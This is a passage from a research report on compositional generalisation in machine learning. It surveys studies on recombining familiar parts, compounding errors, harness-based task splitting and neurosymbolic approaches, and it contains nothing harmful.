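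Premise 1 is more informative if we restrict it to cases where somebody can name the parts and the rule in advance. Experiments show that people can recombine parts in such cases, but the experiments don't measure how much everyday novelty is of this kind. The word "much" in the premise is therefore supported more by plausibility than by data.

### What machines fail on

Machines do fail on some new combinations of familiar parts. The CLIP models of Kempf and colleagues, for example, did poorly on sketches of lions after training on other pictures of lions and sketches of other things. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found similar failures in four image generators. They requested odd scenes, such as a panda in a Hawaiian shirt with melon for eyes, and trained linear classifiers to identify the requested parts from the generator's internal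 activations. The generators did better on the kinds of scene for which these classifiers worked well, with an R² between 0.49 and 0.76. Some failures may therefore occur because the activations don't represent the parts clearly, although something else about a difficult kind of scene could also lower both measures.

Missing combinations are also common in very large datasets. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that most possible pairs of nouns and adjectives never occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. Plausible pairs such as "melted apple" were rare or absent.

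However, many failures involve parts that the model never learned, as with the motor vibration signals and Kalamang sentences in earlier sections. He and colleagues found that training a model on combined tasks helped only modestly when a new task also required a new skill, such as calculating with points in several dimensions.

Known parts can also interact, which makes additive predictions wrong. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) points out that a purely additive model cannot learn whether two things are the same. Suppose the right answer is 1 for two objects of the same colour and 0 otherwise. After training on red with red (1), red with blue (0) and blue with red (0), an additive model predicts 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for blue with blue.

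Premise 2 allows for such cases because it concerns only "many" failures. But nobody seems to have taken a representative sample of a leading model's failures and counted how many involve new combinations, new parts or interactions. The premise is well supported for models whose training data researchers controlled, but much less certain for the leading models of 2026.

### How much data recombination needs

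Premise 3 is provable under strong assumptions. In the earlier example of four attributes with ten values each, an additive function had only 37 free parameters for 10,000 combinations. The number of parameters rises to 523 (1 + 36 + 6 × 81) if every pair of attributes can interact, and to 10,000 if all four can interact at once. Recombination therefore saves a lot of data when interactions involve few parts, but none when they involve all of them.

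These figures apply to a learner that has the right structure built in. An ordinary network has to learn that structure, which can take a lot of data. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024) reports a case where language models learned every sub-task perfectly, but fully learning the combination took almost ten times as much data as all the sub-tasks had needed in total.

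Uselis and colleagues found a similar difference between theory and practice. They considered images with two attributes, such as colour and shape. If a network represents each image as the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, and these vectors are sufficiently independent, a linear classifier trained on two combinations per value can classify all the others correctly. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 combinations. But the networks they trained from scratch developed strongly additive features only when trained on more than about 75% of the combinations.

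Some networks do better. In the parity experiments described earlier, transformers that wrote out their steps needed to train on about 122 of the 6,435 tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also found that the number of training tasks their networks needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Premise 3 is therefore true of some ordinary networks on some problems, but it doesn't follow just from the data having parts.

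### Errors that compound

Errors accumulate across steps, which counts against premise 4. If a task has ten steps, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time independently of the others, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To get all ten right 95% of the time, it would need about 99.5% accuracy on each step.

In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues found evidence for this worry. They represented problems such as multiplying long numbers as graphs of dependent steps, and found that transformers did worse as the graphs became more complex. They concluded that the models matched patterns of steps from training instead of learning a systematic procedure. The models they tested are now very old, so their scores are only of historical interest, but compounding errors remain a problem for any long chain of steps.

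Checking each step can make the whole chain much more reliable. Suppose a perfect checker catches every wrong step and the model gets one more try, which again succeeds 95% of the time. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and all ten succeed 97.5% of the time. Proof assistants such as Lean come close to this for mathematics because they check every step of a formal proof, but most other tasks have no such checker.

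The calculation also assumes that a model is as accurate on a step within a longer task as it is on that step alone. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* that this can be false. They put several independent problems into one prompt and graded each answer separately, so a mistake on one problem could not make another answer wrong. They used only problems that the model had solved in all three attempts. Because it may have solved some of these by luck, they measured its accuracy on single problems in new runs, so that this luck could not explain a drop.

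Most models still did worse when the problems shared a prompt. When Claude Opus 5 was given ten questions together from GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test, its accuracy per question fell by about 7 percentage points. A drop of this size matters if all the answers have to be right. If accuracy per question fell from 99% to 92%, the chance of getting all ten right would fall from 90% to 43%.

Li and colleagues attribute the drop to shorter reasoning. In the open models, whose reasoning they could measure, the amount of reasoning per problem fell roughly as a power of the number of problems k,

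(reasoning on a problem among k) / (reasoning on it alone) ≈ k^m,

with a median m of −0.54. With ten problems, each one therefore gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Problems that normally require long reasoning suffered most, probably because they had the least to spare, while accuracy hardly changed on two sets of questions that required little reasoning. For any one model, largely the same problems failed whatever the number of problems in the prompt.

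This is "composition" in a weaker sense than elsewhere in the argument, because no answer depends on another. The drop also isn't always large. When Li and colleagues put questions from the whole of GPQA-Diamond into groups of six, Claude Opus 5 lost only 0.9 points. The study is still relevant to premise 4 because it shows that a model capable of handling every part can fail because it puts too little effort into each one, which is unrelated to whether the combination is new.

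*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests dependent steps and finds a much more severe failure. Each skill is a soft prompt, a block of 20 learned vectors placed before the input while the language model's own parameters stay fixed. One skill shifts a string of digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328. The skills generally worked very well alone. But when the prompt contained two skills to apply in order, average accuracy was at most 7.6% across seven small models. When each skill ran in its own call, with the first skill's output passed to the second, accuracy was between 88% and 100%.

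Training a skill alongside the other skills fixed the problem only for those particular versions of them. On two of the models, median accuracy rose to 98.0% and 95.3%. The researchers then replaced the partner skills with newly trained versions that did the same operations and scored at least 90% alone, and accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. Two learned skills can therefore do the same job alone without being interchangeable in combination. Soft prompts on small models differ greatly from how leading systems learn skills, so the exact figures may not apply more widely. However, the success of separate calls suggests that it matters where the skills are combined.

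### More data or more combinations

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether making models and datasets larger is enough to produce reliable recombination. Uselis and colleagues trained image networks to name two attributes of each picture, such as its colour and shape. In a basic test with three values per attribute, the networks were trained on six of the nine possible combinations. They were nearly perfect on those six, but their accuracy dropped by 27% to 95% on the other three. In every dataset, though, accuracy on at least one attribute dropped much less, by 3% to 17%. Redhardt and colleagues, by contrast, found that ordinary networks generalised very well to new combinations once they were large enough and trained on enough tasks.

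The tasks in Redhardt and colleagues' main experiments are numerical functions made from modules. Each function has the form

f(x) = Ω × ReLU(z₁Θ₁x + … + z_KΘ_Kx),

where each Θ is the weight matrix of one module, z₁ to z_K set the strength of the K chosen modules, Ω is a matrix shared by all tasks, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With 16 modules, three per task and six possible strengths, there are about 121,000 tasks. The network receives x and a description of the task, and has to produce f(x). In this setting, sufficiently large networks reached an R² between 0.95 and 1.00 on tasks left out of training. They did so with six kinds of task description, including one that consisted only of examples.

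Much of the disagreement comes from what "more data" means. Redhardt and colleagues added data with new combinations of modules. In one experiment, Uselis and colleagues quadrupled the number of images but kept the same combinations, and drops of 60% to 80% remained. Their networks, too, improved when they added new combinations or more values for each attribute.

The experiment with more images was also impossible to solve without further assumptions. Each attribute had three values, and each value appeared in only one combination, as if every red object were a square, every blue one a circle and every green one a triangle. A network could get both labels right by looking only at the colour, and more pictures of red squares would never reveal the mistake. Redhardt and colleagues prove that their tasks have the same limitation if one group of modules never occurs with the rest. Their networks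 generalised less well when the researchers separated the modules this way.

This doesn't explain the failures on the basic test, where every value occurred in two combinations and the training data linked all the values. One likely reason is that six combinations are easy to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues argue that memorising becomes less practical as the number of combinations grows. They prove that a network can approximate all the tasks in their family with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules, whereas the size needed to memorise every task grows exponentially. Their proof doesn't show that training will find such a network. The image networks also had a harder job, because they had to find colour and shape among the pixels, while Redhardt and colleagues' networks received the task description separately from the data.

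Making a model larger does not guarantee better compositional generalisation either. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study of translating sentences into formal queries, in which larger fine-tuned models performed the same as or worse than smaller ones on new combinations. In-context learning improved with model size but still did worse than smaller fine-tuned models.

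Web-scale pretraining does not remove the need for varied combinations either. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP and DINOv2, another large pretrained image model, by fitting attribute vectors to only two combinations per value. On every dataset, the best model was over 90% accurate on at least one attribute, but no model was reliable on every attribute. Scale seems to help if it adds distinct combinations that link all the parts, but adding similar examples does little.

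### Rewarding combined tasks

As described earlier, reinforcement learning brought modest gains on compositional benchmarks. Fu and Liu also measured how often at least one of several sampled answers was correct. On SCAN's length split, a model with only supervised training succeeded 11.0% of the time with one answer and 23.8% with ten. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 23.9% and 24.4%. The pattern was similar on the hardest part of CFQ. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, but hardly increased the number of commands it could solve at all.

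He and colleagues asked whether it is better to train on separate skills or on combinations of them. Their tasks involve data structures, such as lists and search trees. A single-skill task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might then delete the item at position 0, giving [2, 4, 3], and insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3]. An error in the first step would usually make the final list wrong.

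In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on either single skills or tasks that combine them, for the same number of steps. Training on single skills improved those skills but did little for combined tasks. Training on combined tasks substantially improved performance on them, and the model did about as well on single skills as the one trained only on those. Part of the advantage could come from extra practice, since a combined task contains several operations, but that can't explain all of it. In the hardest setting, where a model has to work on separate branches and then merge the results, all the models were almost perfect on the single skills, yet the one trained only on those fell to nearly zero on larger combined tasks. The model trained on combined tasks did much better, but it also got much worse as the tasks grew.

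He and colleagues explain the difference with a bound,

probability of failing a combined task ≤ C × ε,

where ε is the error rate on single-skill training tasks. To calculate C, one takes each situation that can arise in a combined task, divides the expected number of times it arises by its share of the single-skill training data, and uses the largest result. If a ten-step task consists of exactly the situations that the model practised, in the same proportions, C is 10. With an error rate of 5%, the bound is then 50%, a little above the 40% that independent errors would give.

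The bound becomes much worse if combined tasks contain situations that were rare in training. For example, an insertion may leave a list in a state that rarely occurred in the single-skill exercises. Suppose half of the ten steps are of a kind that made up only 5% of the training data. C is then at least 5/0.05 = 100, and the bound allows the model to fail every combined task. Such complete failure is possible, because a model that gets exactly that 5% wrong has an error rate of only 5% on single skills but fails every combined task that includes such a step.

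He and colleagues found the same pattern in a small trial in which a model had to call one or several software tools. Their results support a limited form of premise 4. Practice with some combinations helps with longer and differently structured ones, but practice without combinations is not enough, and someone has to supply the combinations.

### Splitting a task into familiar calls

A more recent approach leaves part of the combining to an ordinary program. Language models usually work inside a harness, the software that decides what text the model receives and what to do with its output. Many harnesses put the whole history of the task into the prompt, which can become very long and unlike anything in training as the task goes on. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies harnesses that avoid this by splitting the task.

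Their main example is the Recursive Language Model (RLM). It stores a long text outside the prompt, and a "root" model writes short programs that can split the text, send each piece to a new language model call, and combine the answers. To count the spam in 5,000 messages, for example, the root model might write a program that sends 50 messages at a time to a separate call for labelling, then counts the spam labels. With 50,000 messages, the program makes 1,000 calls instead of 100, but each call still receives 50 messages.

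Zhang and colleagues call such a solution "locally in-distribution" because every call receives a familiar kind of input, even though the task as a whole is new. Errors also do less harm in this example than in a chain of dependent steps, since one wrong label changes the total by one without affecting the other labels.

"In-distribution" has a looser meaning here than elsewhere in this report. It covers any prompt a model can reasonably respond to, whether or not similar prompts occurred in training. This risks circularity, because a call would count as in-distribution whenever the model succeeds. Zhang and colleagues partly avoid the problem by measuring the pieces separately. On a task similar to the spam example, the calls labelled their pieces about as accurately in the long tests as in training. The root model's programs for long tasks also closely resembled programs that had succeeded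 on short ones.

To test generalisation to longer tasks, the researchers trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, by reinforcement learning only on short versions of the tasks. Lengths are in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes.

| Test | Training length | Test length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 | 32,000–64,000 | 2–4 million | 64 |
| Ada-LEval | 8,000 | 128,000 | 16 |
| LongBenchPro | 32,000 | 256,000 | 8 |
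| OOLONG | 32,000 | 256,000 | 8 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 8,000 | 32,000 | 4 |
| GraphWalks | up to 128,000 | 256,000–1 million | 2–8 |

As training went on, the RLM's scores on the short and long tests rose together. The model without a harness often did better on the short training tasks but improved less on the long tests. Someone comparing the two only on short tasks might therefore have chosen the wrong one. Part of the difference is unsurprising, because some of the long inputs did not fit into the model's normal context window, and Zhang and colleagues had to extend it artificially.

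The same method also worked across subjects. After training to find texts with a similar writing style, the RLM got better at finding similar mathematics problems. Training on the opinions in Twitter posts helped it find errors in language-model transcripts. The root model can split up the tasks in the same way and leave the subject-specific details to the individual calls.

Separate calls were most useful when the task required judgement. On GraphWalks, which requires following links in a network, a harness that could write programs but not make further calls also generalised well, because the same program solves the short and long versions. That harness did worse on OOLONG, which involves labelling many short texts. Another harness, Pi, could make calls but often learned methods that work only for short inputs, such as reading a fixed part of the data or writing out a long list by hand.

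Training on short tasks transferred much less well to eight harder benchmarks that did not share an obvious way of splitting the task. The table shows average scores.

| Set-up | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| RLM before training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| RLM after reinforcement learning on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| RLM after reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
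| RLM after imitating solutions to synthetic tasks | – | 58.5 |

The harness initially lowered the score of the weaker model, Qwen3-30B, and training on short tasks only restored it to the level the model reached without the harness. Training also reduced the model's use of separate calls from 50% of tasks to 36%. The stronger model benefited from the harness immediately but gained only 2.4 points from training on the short tasks.

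The best result came from a more targeted method. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 study examples from each benchmark's family of tasks, work out a good way to split them, and create easier artificial tasks with the same solution but different content. Qwen3.8-27B then learned from worked solutions to them, which raised its average by 12.4 points and cut the number of turns by almost two thirds. The method is useful, but it is weaker evidence of generalisation to new problems, because Claude Opus 5.5 designed the training tasks with knowledge of the test families, so the model had already seen how to split the test tasks, although their content was new.

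A last experiment measures compounding errors directly. Zhang and colleagues chose 87 tasks that the improved model solved 97.5% of the time, and gave it four in a row, each available only after it had solved the one before. If combining the tasks added no difficulty, it should have solved all four at least about 0.975⁴ = 90% of the time, since it had two attempts at each. It solved all four only 55.2% of the time, working through them within one growing history.

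Zhang and colleagues then trained the model to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of the harness, which raised the figure to 77.5%. Giving the model only a hint to do this lowered the figure to 47.2%. The harness can therefore make recombination considerably more reliable, but the model has to learn how to divide the work, and some of the loss from combining tasks remains. The approach also depends on splitting tasks into fairly independent pieces, so it helps less when the right treatment of one piece depends on all the others.

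### Coverage, symbols and human judgements of similarity

The simplest alternative to recombination is broader data coverage. As the experiments on domain contamination showed, a model can handle sketches and paintings well because its training data include many of them. This works for styles because there are relatively few, but the number of combinations grows too fast for any dataset to cover. Recombination also depends on coverage, since a model cannot recombine parts it has hardly seen. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, generalisation got noticeably worse when a few modules were rare in training, but not when a few were especially common.

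Another option is to build rules into the system. Neurosymbolic systems, including the RLM, combine neural networks with explicit symbolic parts, such as logical rules or a program that searches for solutions. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) describe better generalisation to unfamiliar combinations as a hypothesis with some encouraging results. Such systems have generalised from adding short numbers to adding longer ones, and from solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with few disks to solving it with more. One would expect explicit rules to help most in problems like these, where the rules are known and stay the same.

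A correct rule is of little use if the network attaches the wrong meanings to the symbols. Marra and colleagues give the example of a driving system that has to stop for red lights and for pedestrians. The network may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, because both require the car to stop. It then makes the right decision every time in training, so the mistake goes unnoticed. But if an emergency vehicle combines the same network with a new rule that allows it to cross red lights, it may not stop for pedestrians.

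Exact symbolic reasoning can also take a lot of computation when there are many possibilities to consider, although approximations often help. Explicit rules make the combining step more dependable, but somebody has to know the rules, and the system must still find the right parts to combine.

A third approach aims to bring a network's representations closer to human judgements of similarity. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that image models fail to capture some of the levels at which people organise concepts. People recognise that two dogs of different breeds are alike, and also that a dog is more like a fish than like a lorry. They first trained a model to imitate human similarity judgements, then used it to adjust large pretrained image models. The adjusted models agreed better with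 people and were more robust to distribution shift.

This could help with a different kind of novelty from the one in premise 2. A model can treat an unfamiliar breed of dog sensibly if it represents the animal close to other dogs, and the breed need not be a new combination of known parts. Better similarity judgements might also give a model better parts to recombine, but measuring that would require tests with missing combinations, like those of Uselis and colleagues.
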